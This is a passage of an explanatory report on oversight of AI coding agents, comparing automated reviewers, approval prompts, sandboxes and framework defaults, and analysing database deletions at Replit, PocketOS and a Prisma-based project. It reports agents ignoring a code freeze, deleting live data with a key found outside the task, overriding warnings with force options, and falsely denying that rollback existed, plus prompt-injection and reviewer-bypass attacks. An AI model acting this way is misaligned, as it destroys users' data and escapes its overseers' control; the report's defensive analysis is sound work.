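These results reflect differences between the models more than between the reviewers. With no reviewer, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so Anthropic's reviewer had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access, and OpenAI's setup with Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. The test is therefore better evidence that a reviewer can help a vulnerable agent than that Anthropic's reviewer is better than OpenAI's. It also used versions from July, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly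 before Anthropic published the results.

### Which people should a reviewer have to beat?

Anthropic's strongest reply to these criticisms is that few people review every action carefully. Users approve nearly all prompts, and many have written rules to avoid being prompted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), the independent survey of 203 coding agent users mentioned earlier, found that knowing about the danger did not seem to make people more careful. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who had not. For most kinds of action, people who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others did.

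But the share who often approved without close review varied by action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, found that people review more closely when an action is risky or the task is important, and less closely when they trust the agent or are short of time. An average over all prompts can therefore hide careful reading of the few that worry people most.

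People also did much better than 13.6% in a study that made reading easy. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who decided whether to approve each action themselves blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

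The result was probably better because Yan described each action in plain language, a session had only 18 prompts, and overreach was common enough to keep people alert. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the participants who reviewed every action themselves, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68% of overreaching actions.

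In another group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of them, so this group blocked slightly less overreach than the group that reviewed every action. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven actions the task required. Who makes the final decision matters as much as how well the model spots a problem. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all tell the agent about a block before involving a person, which avoids careless approvals but leaves the person out of some decisions they might have made well.

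Suppose an engineer catches 95% of dangerous commands when they read the prompt properly and none when they don't read it. By this rough estimate, they would have to read about 94% of prompts to match the reviewer's 89% catch rate, and about 87% to match the 83% it caught among real cases of overreach. Few people could keep that up through hundreds of prompts, but someone who sees five a day realistically could.

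The total harm also depends on how much more the agent does once it stops asking. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the reviewer 116, so on those figures auto mode lets fewer through unless the agent attempts nearly eight times as many. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This doesn't mean it does nine times as much work or attempts nine times as many dangerous commands, but if it attempts enough more of them, losses could rise despite a higher catch rate.

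For people who had already switched off the prompts, the case for a reviewer is much simpler, since the alternative is no check at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let actions run without approval. In 31, the prompt told them too little to make a sensible decision, for example by showing a command without its effect on their files. (Some reports had both problems.)

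A startup can also divide the work, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends, by handling low-risk, reversible actions automatically and sending irreversible or high-impact ones to a person. The paper also recommends limiting how many requests each person reviews and planting known errors among them to measure how many that person catches. A startup that did this would know its own engineers' catch rate instead of relying on Anthropic's. In Turan's model of a reviewer who tires, safety first rises and then falls as the reviewer receives more requests, though Turan has not yet tested this on people.

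Anthropic's advice is compatible with this division. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August it reported that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure, but still recommended that people check important changes to live systems themselves.

### Willison's case for sandboxes

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that an automated reviewer is better than constant approval prompts, but he does not want to depend on either. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) objected that AI-based protection is non-deterministic, so the same situation can produce different verdicts. He wants agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections.

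The difference matters most when someone is trying to get past the safeguard. If each attempt has a 5.83% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. A sandbox that blocks the connection needed to send data out will block every attempt, unless the sandbox itself has a flaw.

When Anthropic published its August results, Willison agreed that approval fatigue was real but pointed out that auto mode had let through 11% of dangerous commands. Willison also asked for more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode in a claimed 80% of attempts. Willison endorsed Rehberger's advice to isolate unattended agents,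 restrict their network access and keep passwords and keys away from them.

The makers of these reviewers do not claim that the tools are secure boundaries. Cursor calls its reviewer a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Trębacz and colleagues found that people and automated tests sometimes misled OpenAI's reviewer, and they do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

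A sandbox has the opposite weakness, because its restrictions don't depend on what the user wants. If the shop's engineer lets the agent reach the customer database with a key that permits changes, the sandbox will treat correcting one invoice and deleting every customer the same way. A person or a program still has to judge the command, which is why Codex and Cursor pair their sandboxes with a reviewer.

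## What oversight do agent frameworks switch on by default?

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are finished products, and an engineer is usually there to answer their prompts. A startup that builds its own agent, such as one that handles refunds for online shops, often starts from a framework, which is a library of ready-made harness code. Any default setting the startup doesn't change becomes part of its product.

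The well-known frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Microsoft's Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) all run tool calls without human approval unless the developer adds an approval step.

| Framework (date or version) | Approval of tool calls | Limit on steps | Code isolation and logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (1 December 2026) | None until the developer calls `interrupt()` | — | The developer supplies the storage that saves a paused run |
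| CrewAI (1.14) | Human input is optional | `max_retry_limit` allows 2 retries after an error, and `max_iter` caps the steps in a task | No built-in tool for running code; `verbose` turns on detailed logs |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (25 November 2026) | None until the developer sets `needsApproval` on a tool | A run fails when it reaches its turn limit | Left to the developer |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (2026) | `approval_mode` is `never_require` | — | — |
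| Google ADK (limit as of 13 November 2026) | None until the developer sets `require_confirmation`, an experimental feature | `max_llm_calls` is 500 | Saving uploaded files for audits is optional |

A dash means that the guides cited in this section give no default, not that the framework lacks the feature.

### What developers have to add

Microsoft attaches the approval mode to each tool. *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* gives the default as `never_require`, and Dev Leader's *Tool Approval and Human-in-the-Loop in Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) describes the same automatic behaviour in the version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. But in a sample program in Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, a comment explains that the sample uses `never_require` for brevity and that developers should use `always_require`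 in production. Microsoft therefore recommends a stricter setting than the one developers get by doing nothing. (The tool in that sample looks up the weather, so asking every time would be pointless.)

Even sample code that demonstrates approval can mislead a developer who copies it. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a customer asks an agent to cancel an order. The run pauses, and the program prints that it needs approval and then approves the cancellation itself. Microsoft's tutorial also fills in "True" as the user's answer, with a comment that the developer should replace it. If a startup shipped either program unchanged, its code would appear to include human oversight, but no person would decide whether to approve the agent's action.

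In LangGraph, the developer can pause a run anywhere, including inside a tool, and the run then waits indefinitely for an answer. LangChain, which makes the framework, warns that when the answer arrives, LangGraph restarts the current step from its first line. If that step pays a refund and then pauses for someone to approve the email to the customer, the customer may get the refund twice. LangChain recommends putting actions like the refund after the pause, and checking after a long wait that the facts behind the approval still hold. A colleague may have already paid the refund in the meantime.

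OpenAI's framework also has guardrails, which automatically check inputs, outputs or tool calls. The input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and the output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. If a reception agent passes a complaint to a refund agent, and a third agent writes the reply, neither kind of check covers the refund. OpenAI recommends putting the check on the tool that issues the refund.

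CrewAI has been stricter about running code. It lists `allow_code_execution` as off by default and offers a "safe" mode, which runs code in an isolated Docker container, and an "unsafe" mode, which runs it directly on the machine. According to codehalwell's *Agent API reference*, a third-party guide, version 1.14 deprecated these settings and no longer includes the tool that ran the code. This removes both the unsafe mode and the ready-made Docker isolation, so developers now have to connect their own sandbox.

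According to CrewAI's FAQ, agents can delegate tasks to one another by default. An agent without a refund tool might therefore arrange a refund by asking another agent that has one.

The limits in the table count steps rather than money. Google's cap of 500 model calls per run mainly protects against an agent stuck in a loop. At an illustrative 4 cents a call, the cap would stop the loop after $20 of model calls. It does not control how much of a customer's money the agent can spend. Google's *Runtime Configuration* allows unlimited calls, but Google does not recommend this in production.

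### A refund agent, with and without approval

Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* uses a tool that reimburses people as its example. Adapted for the refund startup, the Python program changes like this:

```python
# Defaults alone
tools = [FunctionTool(refund)]

# Approval above $1,000
async def over_limit(amount, tool_context):
    return amount > 1000

tools = [FunctionTool(refund, require_confirmation=over_limit)]
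```

When a customer asks for a $2,500 refund, the model writes a call to `refund` with that amount. By default, ADK runs the function, which pays the refund. In the version with the `over_limit` check, ADK first passes the amount to `over_limit`, which returns "true", so ADK holds the refund and sends a confirmation request. The startup's software has to show the request to someone and return their answer with the request's identifier. A $45 refund goes through without confirmation in both versions.

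The rule takes only a few lines to write, but the startup also needs a screen or chat channel where requests appear and a person to answer them. For a firm of ten people with customers in every time zone, these cost more than writing the rule.

The startup also has to check who is answering. In Google's TypeScript sample, a request for more than $1,000 produces a message that a manager must approve it. But the code checks only that somebody confirmed the request, and reports that a manager approved it. In the demonstration interface, the person asking for the money could confirm it themselves. Another setting would let a "yes" typed in the chat count as confirmation, but Google's *ADK for TypeScript* lists it as off by default.

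The threshold has a bigger gap, because it applies to each refund separately. An agent that paid $1,000 with each model call could give away almost $500,000 before reaching Google's default limit, without anyone approving a payment. Adding up the day's refunds inside the function would close the gap. Never keeping more than $5,000 in the payment account would also close it, even if the function had a bug.

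Developers can write the same rule in other frameworks. OpenAI's *人間の介入(HITL)* ("Human intervention") describes how `needsApproval` can be a function that examines the contents of the call. OpenAI and Google both added approval some time after launch, OpenAI in version 0.8.0 of its Python framework and Google in version 1.14.0 of its own. A startup still using an older release would have to build its own approval step.

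### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can run commands, edit files and send messages for its owner. It spread quickly among individuals, first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. In January 2026 its developers called running an agent with this much access "spicy" and advised users to start with the least access that still worked.

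The security company Palo Alto Networks criticised the "excessive agency" in OpenClaw's design. Its *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* applies Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent is vulnerable if it can see private data, read content from strangers and send information out. A prompt injection hidden in an email could then make the agent send its owner's files to an attacker.

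OpenClaw's developers have since tightened some defaults and loosened others. An earlier default, recorded in *fix: default exec security to allowlist*, required commands on the user's own machine to match an allowlist, and OpenClaw asked about any others. Version 2026.3.31 began blocking new plugins and skills by default if a scan found critical signs of dangerous code (OpenClaw, 2026). Version 2026.4.2 removed both the allowlist requirement and the prompts for commands on the user's machine, a change the release notes call "YOLO mode" (OpenClaw, 2026).

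Approval prompts were still off by default in late November 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. For people who turn them back on, the developers have kept a stricter rule that blocks a command if it needs approval and nobody can be reached.

OpenClaw's developers defend the default as suitable for one trusted owner. In May they called it "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", meaning they chose this user experience deliberately. Their strict defaults limit who can give the agent orders. OpenClaw requires a login, accepts connections only from the same computer and ignores direct messages from unknown senders until the owner approves them. The developers say most failures happen because someone messaged the agent and it did what they asked.

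These defaults do little to protect against the email with hidden instructions, because the owner asks the agent to read it. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge this problem and recommend designing systems on the assumption that someone can manipulate the model. They say hard limits have to come from tool rules, approvals, sandboxes and lists of permitted senders. But approvals and the sandbox are off until the owner turns them on, so the default setup is considerably weaker than the one they recommend.

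The defaults also suit a personal assistant much better than a startup's product. In September 2026 OpenClaw's developers said they supported use by one operator or by a team whose members trust each other. If the refund startup let all its customers message one OpenClaw agent, any customer could try to use every tool the agent had. The developers recommend separate installations and credentials for people who do not trust each other.

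OpenClaw later added an optional automated reviewer, which its *Safer Than YOLO* presents as a better fit for companies. Commands on the allowlist run immediately. The reviewer receives every other command, along with the folder it will run in and some technical details. At launch, the reviewer could approve a single low-risk command and had to send anything uncertain to a person. By November, it could also approve medium-risk commands and reject a command outright.

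The information listed for OpenClaw's reviewer does not include the user's request, which Claude Code's reviewer receives. With only the command, a reviewer would struggle to tell a requested deletion from an unwanted one. But because OpenClaw's reviewer is a separate model, an owner can run the agent on a small local model and pay for a stronger one only when a command needs a decision.

The developers wrote that they were not changing the default "today", but would consider making the reviewer the safer default for more users if it proved useful in testing. In August, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) introduced a choice of read-only, guarded, workspace or full access for each session. Existing sessions without a per-session setting kept the old global one, so someone who installed OpenClaw in April and never looked at the settings again could keep the no-prompt default after updating.

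### Sandboxes with and without prompts

Dropping approval prompts is less risky when the agent works in a closed environment. Docker's *Cursor* describes a sandbox that runs the Cursor agent in bypass mode by default, so it acts without those prompts. Docker keeps the engineer's personal Cursor settings out of the sandbox. If the engineer signs in through a browser, a program outside the sandbox handles the login, so the agent never holds the credentials.

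That protects the Cursor account, but the agent can still use whatever is in the project folder. If the shop's engineer has saved a database password there, the agent can read it, and the customer records are safe only if something else stops the agent from connecting to the database. Docker's default therefore works much better for project folders that contain no live passwords.

The code editor Zed combines a sandbox with approval prompts. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, commands can write inside the project and read most of the computer, but they need the user's approval to use the network. The user can allow one website or all of them, and can do so for one action, for the current conversation, or permanently. An engineer tired of the requests can permanently allow every website, so approval fatigue can weaken the sandbox too.

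Zed has one limit that users cannot override while the sandbox is on. Commands cannot change the project's Git data, even if the user has approved writing anywhere else on the computer. This data includes the project's version history and settings that can make Git run other programs.

The agent can still get around the sandbox through code that a person runs later. For example, it might add a harmful command to the project's build file, which the engineer then runs in an ordinary terminal with full access to the machine. Zed warns about this and recommends reading the changes before saving them to the project's history. On Linux, Zed may also run a command without isolation if the sandbox cannot start. It shows a warning in the output, but an engineer who left the agent working overnight would not see it until after the command had run.

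### Why do framework makers choose these defaults?

The approval guides from LangChain, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google do not cite expected model improvements as a reason for their defaults. This is weak evidence that such expectations played no role, since technical guides rarely explain why a company chose a setting. A comparison of two OpenAI products is a better test. *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex as running in a sandbox with no network access by default, while OpenAI tells users of its framework to add their own review and enforcement. OpenAI presumably has the same forecast of model progress for both products, so the forecast cannot explain the difference.

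A division of responsibility better explains the difference in defaults. OpenAI knows that Codex will edit code on an engineer's computer, but it doesn't know whether a developer's tool will check the weather or cancel orders. It warns developers that their applications don't inherit Codex's automated reviewer. For security work, it also tells them to restrict file and network access separately, record decisions, and block any action whose review fails or times out.

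A practical reason for this division is that many framework agents run on servers with nobody watching. If they needed approval for every call by default, they would stall waiting for answers that never came. But framework makers could still make the developer choose. If a tool wouldn't load until someone had marked whether it needed approval, the refund startup would take a minute to decide, and nobody would have to guess whether it had considered the risk.

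Convenience is the other stated reason. Microsoft mentions brevity in its sample, Zed describes its default as a balance between security and convenience, and OpenClaw's developers cite speed and "operator choice". They also recommend the strongest current models for agents with tools, and advise owners who use small models to turn on the sandbox for every session. This makes a better model a partial substitute for containment, but the advice is about models people can already use, not ones they expect in the future.

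The startup using the framework may be the one betting on better models. A founder who expects a much better model in six months has little reason to build an approval screen now, and the framework works without one. The current agent then runs with the autonomy meant for a later model, even if nobody at the startup or the framework's maker decided that it was ready.

No known study measures how many developers leave these settings unchanged. The closest evidence is that about half of Claude Code's users had created rules to avoid some of its approval prompts. Those prompts kept interrupting them, which gave them a reason to look at the settings. Developers using a framework that never prompts for approval get no such reminder, so its defaults may well last longer. Researchers could get a rough answer by searching public code for tools that pay refunds or delete records and counting how many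 require approval, although the most valuable systems are probably in private code.

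## What failed in the database deletions, and what did firms change?

A startup that never reviews its agent's permissions may not learn what they allow until the agent destroys something. Coding agents reportedly deleted the live databases of a business community in July 2025, a small software company in April 2026 and a hobby project in July 2026. The agents and models differed, but each agent had enough access to erase all the live data.

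### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service in which people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app on Replit around a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and came back to find that the agent had erased the database. Dhaka Stream reports that the lost data covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but many of the other details come only from Lemkin.

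Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, according to SaaStr, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Repeating the warnings may have made the model more likely to obey, but it could not block a command. If no software checks each tool call against the freeze, and the database accepts the agent's key, the deletion goes through. An enforced freeze would have taken away the agent's permission to change the database.

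Replit was in the best position to do that, because it ran both the agent and the database. SaaStr considers the biggest problem to be that the development version and the live app shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. When the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands, and these affected live records instead of test data. Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* explains that sharing one database had made changes simpler. That reason is convenience, which doesn't depend on any forecast about models.

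When Lemkin then asked the agent about undoing the deletion, it wrongly told him that nobody could. Masad said that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack pointed out that Replit's beginner's guide already described a rollback that included database changes, and Neon, which hosted the databases, typically kept up to seven days of history. Lemkin had a working safeguard all along, and Replit recovered the data.

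### What Replit changed

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Separating the databases can come much closer to meeting that standard than using a better model, which can only make a deletion less likely.

Replit separated the development and live databases within days. At first the separation covered new apps, and developers had to move changes from the development database to the live one by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) also lists a more comprehensive rollback system and an agent that consults the documentation before it answers. In August Replit gave the agent direct access to its documentation and redesigned the database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart. Reading the documentation makes the agent less likely to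 deny that rollback exists, but it doesn't limit what the agent can delete.

The separation has since become stricter. Replit no longer lets the agent modify the production database, and the agent can read live data only through a read-only copy. It can still add or remove tables and columns in the development database, and those structural changes reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any change that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. A conventional program called drizzle-kit, rather than the agent, works out the structural changes. Thom describes this process as deterministic, meaning that the same two databases always produce the same changes.

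A careless approval can still lose data. If the online shop ran on Replit and the agent renamed the column `email` to `contact_email`, Replit would ask the owner at publishing whether the column had been renamed. If the owner did not confirm the rename, Replit would drop the old column and every address in it. But the owner would be asked once per release, instead of dozens of times an hour, and could test the result on a copy first.

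The rule also covers only the database that Replit manages. Some apps use an outside database through an address saved in their settings, and an agent with that address and a key with broad permissions could presumably change live data. Another weakness was that copying an older app also copied its database address, so the original and the copy, including their published versions, used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

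Replit now separates planning from building less strictly. It launched Plan mode in September 2025 so that users could discuss the work and agree a list of tasks before the agent built anything (Replit, 2025). In June 2026, Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode* still described a switch that let the agent plan without modifying code. The page has since been reworded, and it tells users to ask for a plan in ordinary language, "without a separate mode", because Replit can recognise when planning would help. Users who want only a plan have to say so explicitly.

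Replit is relying on the agent's judgement in place of a switch, and an instruction to plan without building is the same kind of safeguard that failed Lemkin. The consequences should be milder now that the agent cannot write to the live database. Replit loosened the check on the agent's behaviour but tightened the limit on its access, which fits the earlier argument that firms gain more from containment as they let agents do more.

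### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, vehicles and payments. The deletion happened on 24 April 2026, though many reports give the date as 25 April, when the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote about it.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reports that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the service. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found the key it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, and within nine seconds the production database was gone, apparently with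 its backups.

The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their reservations. Crane spent the day helping these firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected and that it had broken its safety rules. Crane presents this as a confession, but the model wrote it after the event, and it may not describe what produced the command. The rules are better evidence of what failed. Crane says that Cursor and PocketOS had both instructed the agent not to take destructive actions unless asked. As with Lemkin's freeze, no software enforced those instructions.

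### Where Crane's and Railway's accounts differ

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms the central facts. The agent found a long-lived key on the user's machine with access to the whole account, and Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume immediately. Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

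Railway's staff already knew about this difference. On 13 April, eleven days before Crane's loss, a customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API request and lost live data. The customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. It is unclear whether the customer got the data back. The post doesn't mention an agent, so the request may have been too dangerous for anyone to use.

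Crane and Railway disagree about how far customers could have protected themselves:

| | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Every key could do everything, and customers had asked for narrower ones for years | Narrower keys existed, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | They were in the same volume and disappeared with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept separate disaster backups elsewhere |
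| Recovery | No answer after more than 30 hours | Railway later restored all the data |

Railway's point about keys addresses only part of the complaint. Crane wanted to limit what a key could do, but the narrower keys Railway lists for scripts limit where a key works. If PocketOS needed a key to manage domains for its live service, even a key confined to that service might have been able to delete the live volume.

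The accounts of the backups are easier to reconcile, since Railway still had copies that its staff could recover but Crane could not see or use. Those copies did not help the rental firms on Saturday morning. PocketOS could have limited its loss to about a day of bookings, instead of three months, by keeping a nightly copy with another company. Railway could have protected all its customers by applying its website's delay to the API.

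Cursor's part in the deletion is known only from Crane's account, as no public reply from Cursor is known. Crane doesn't say whether the agent had to ask before running commands. Cursor's sandbox originally blocked network access, so under that setting a request to Railway would have needed the user's approval. Someone may have approved it, put the command on an allowlist, or turned these protections off. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether Cursor's safeguards failed or were not in use.

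### What Railway changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the API would also delay volume deletions for 48 hours, and gave the agent's deletion as the reason. Railway delayed backup deletions too and promised to make it clearer what each key can access. Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS was working with Railway on further improvements.

The delay was still in force in August. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asked staff to remove an unwanted volume immediately, and Railway's support bot replied that nobody could shorten the delay. That is annoying for the customer, but a delay that staff could waive on request would protect less against an agent that can also write to support.

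A 48-hour delay is long enough in a case like Crane's, where the founder noticed within minutes. If an agent deleted a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours would have passed and the data would be gone. Railway emails a restore link when a customer deletes a volume through the website. Such an email matters more when no person requested the deletion. The delay also doesn't protect records that an agent erases inside a database, because the volume is not deleted.

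Crane had asked for more, including a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message. Railway chose the delay instead. A confirmation would have interrupted the automated scripts that rely on the API, while a delay barely affects them and still works if the person who would confirm is tired or careless. Customers on Railway's forum also wanted keys with narrower permissions, as one wrote in reply to sungkhum in the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*.

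Railway expects agents to do much more of the work on its platform, often for people with little experience, and gives this as a reason to build more ways to undo mistakes. On 23 April, according to Crane, it was already promoting a service that connects agents to its platform. But Railway did not change the API that let a single request erase a database until after the next day's loss.

Abdelwahab recommends that same service for its short-lived keys and fixed set of tools, but overstates the protection in saying that they make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". PocketOS's agent never used the route designed for agents. It found a key on the disk and sent its own request, and any agent that finds another such key can do the same. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for this. Railway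 runs such tests on its own agent, but a customer's agent with a powerful key doesn't have to pass them.

### A test database that was live, July 2026

The evidence for the third deletion is weaker. A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal project within ten minutes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July. No outside investigator has examined it, but the developer's account matches the database toolmaker's explanation of how a command can erase live data.

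The tool is Prisma, which programs use to read and change databases. Developers change a database's structure through migrations, which are files of commands run in order. Older versions of Prisma ran all the existing migrations on a spare "shadow" database to compare them with a planned structure. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma, says the tool wiped this database at the start of every run, without asking, because it was supposed to be disposable. Some hosting services require developers to supply the shadow database's address themselves.

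The agent reportedly gave the address of the live database to `prisma migrate diff`, a command whose name suggests a harmless comparison. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated set of migrations. The Russian news site SecurityLab reports that two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content, partly from backups.

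Prisma had already tried to stop agents from wiping databases. Its *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* announced that the tool would detect popular agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, and require explicit permission before they ran `prisma migrate reset`. The check didn't apply to the July command, which had a different name but the same effect, because this kind of guard covers only the commands its makers list.

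Madden thinks warnings work poorly for agents. When a warning stops an automated command, the error message often names the option that overrides it, such as `--force`, and an agent trying to finish its task will use that option. Prisma 8 therefore removes the reset command and the shadow database. It plans migrations by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database. It also records which version of the structure each database has, and won't run a migration planned for a different version.

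Prisma must have designed these features before the July deletion, because Madden's article describing them appeared only two days later. Madden is promoting a product, but admits its main limit, which is that an agent with a key that can change the live database can bypass Prisma and connect directly. Prisma plans to address this with a service that runs migrations itself, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs such a key.

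### What would have stopped each deletion?

| | Replit | PocketOS | July 2026 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | Might have obeyed the freeze | Might have checked which volume it was deleting | Might have set up a real spare database |
| A person reading a prompt | Very likely | Probably, unless they took the volume for a test one | Doubtful |
| An automated reviewer | Probably, since the freeze was in the conversation | Probably, since nobody had asked for a deletion | Uncertain |
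| Containment | Yes, with a separate live database | Yes, with no powerful key on the machine | Yes, with a test database or a read-only key |

These judgements are uncertain because nobody can rerun the events, and the row about stronger models is the least certain. Crane expected critics to say that PocketOS should have used a better model, and replied that Opus 4.6 was the flagship. Three months later its successor, Opus 5, reportedly made a similar mistake, treating live data as disposable. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* described the same model mistaking a user's real folder for a temporary one.

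This does not show that Opus 5 makes such mistakes as often as Opus 4.6. The July developer complained that two weaker models had never wiped the database, but those models may have had less access or better luck. As the earlier expected-loss calculation showed, a more reliable model can still cause more damage overall if its users give it enough extra work.

A confirmation prompt would have helped Lemkin, because he cared about the freeze and had asked to see every change. The agent would have waited until he came back. At PocketOS, the request contained the word "volumeDelete" and a long code identifying the volume, but nothing that marked the volume as production. An attentive engineer should have stopped at "volumeDelete", but a hurried one who knew the agent was working in staging might have assumed it was deleting a test volume.

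To know to reject the command in the July case, a person would have had to know that a command for comparing structures can erase one of the databases it uses, and then recognise the address. According to the incident database, one write-up calls the developer a self-described "vibe coder", someone who builds software mainly by instructing an AI. Such a person would probably have approved the command.

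An automated reviewer might have more information about Prisma than the developer had, but it would also need to identify the address as that of a live database. It could not do this if it saw only the command and the command referred to the address by a short name saved in a settings file. The other deletions would be easier to catch, since the user had forbidden changes in one case and never requested a deletion in the other. A reviewer could still have missed them, as Anthropic's missed 17% of real cases of overreach. Cursor released its own reviewer five weeks after PocketOS lost its data, though the release may not have been a response to the loss.

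Containment is the only row with a "yes" for all three deletions, and another company's investigation also supports containment. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traced a similar loss to a settings file that gave an agent the address of the live database. The agent had not searched for the address. Without that file, Wisp concluded, the same command would have run on a database on the developer's own computer and done no damage. Wisp had restricted its automated release system to two safe database commands, but the agent was working in a separate session that the restriction did not cover.

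The easiest place to add containment differed from case to case. Lemkin depended on Replit to add it. The July developer could have created a test database in a few minutes, and Prisma could have protected every developer who forgot to. At PocketOS, deleting the one file that contained the key would have been enough, but Crane had no reason to think the file was dangerous. A startup can't rely on finding every such key, which is a strong argument for suppliers to delay deletions by default.

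### What incident reports cannot show

These cases do not show how often agents delete databases. No public source reports how many deletions occur or how many times agents work with access to live data, and calculating a rate would require both numbers.

The reported rate of deletions can fall while the true rate rises. Suppose newspapers and forums report 5 deletions in a year when agents complete 1 million sessions, and 10 the next year, when agents complete 10 million. The reported rate has fallen by 80%. But if half of all deletions were reported in the first year and only one in twenty in the second, because they were no longer news, the true number rose from 10 to 200 and the true rate doubled.

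How much publicity a deletion gets depends on who lost the data. Lemkin and Crane, both founders, posted about their losses on X, while a large company has good reasons to keep quiet. The customer who lost a database through Railway's API eleven days before Crane's loss posted on a support forum, and the thread closed automatically.

Several reports may also come from one witness. The incident database links three reports to the July deletion, but one is the developer's Reddit post and the other two appear to retell it. The AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), on the Replit case, reproduces an article from The Register that attributes its account of the events to Lemkin. The database also groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported and calls the later ones "variants", so its number of entries does not measure how often something happened.

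Security companies publish larger totals. Cyera, which sells a product for controlling agents, advertises 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused harm without any attacker. Such a collection is useful mainly for finding cases to investigate. Dividing 188 by an estimate of how many firms use agents would not give a meaningful measure of risk.

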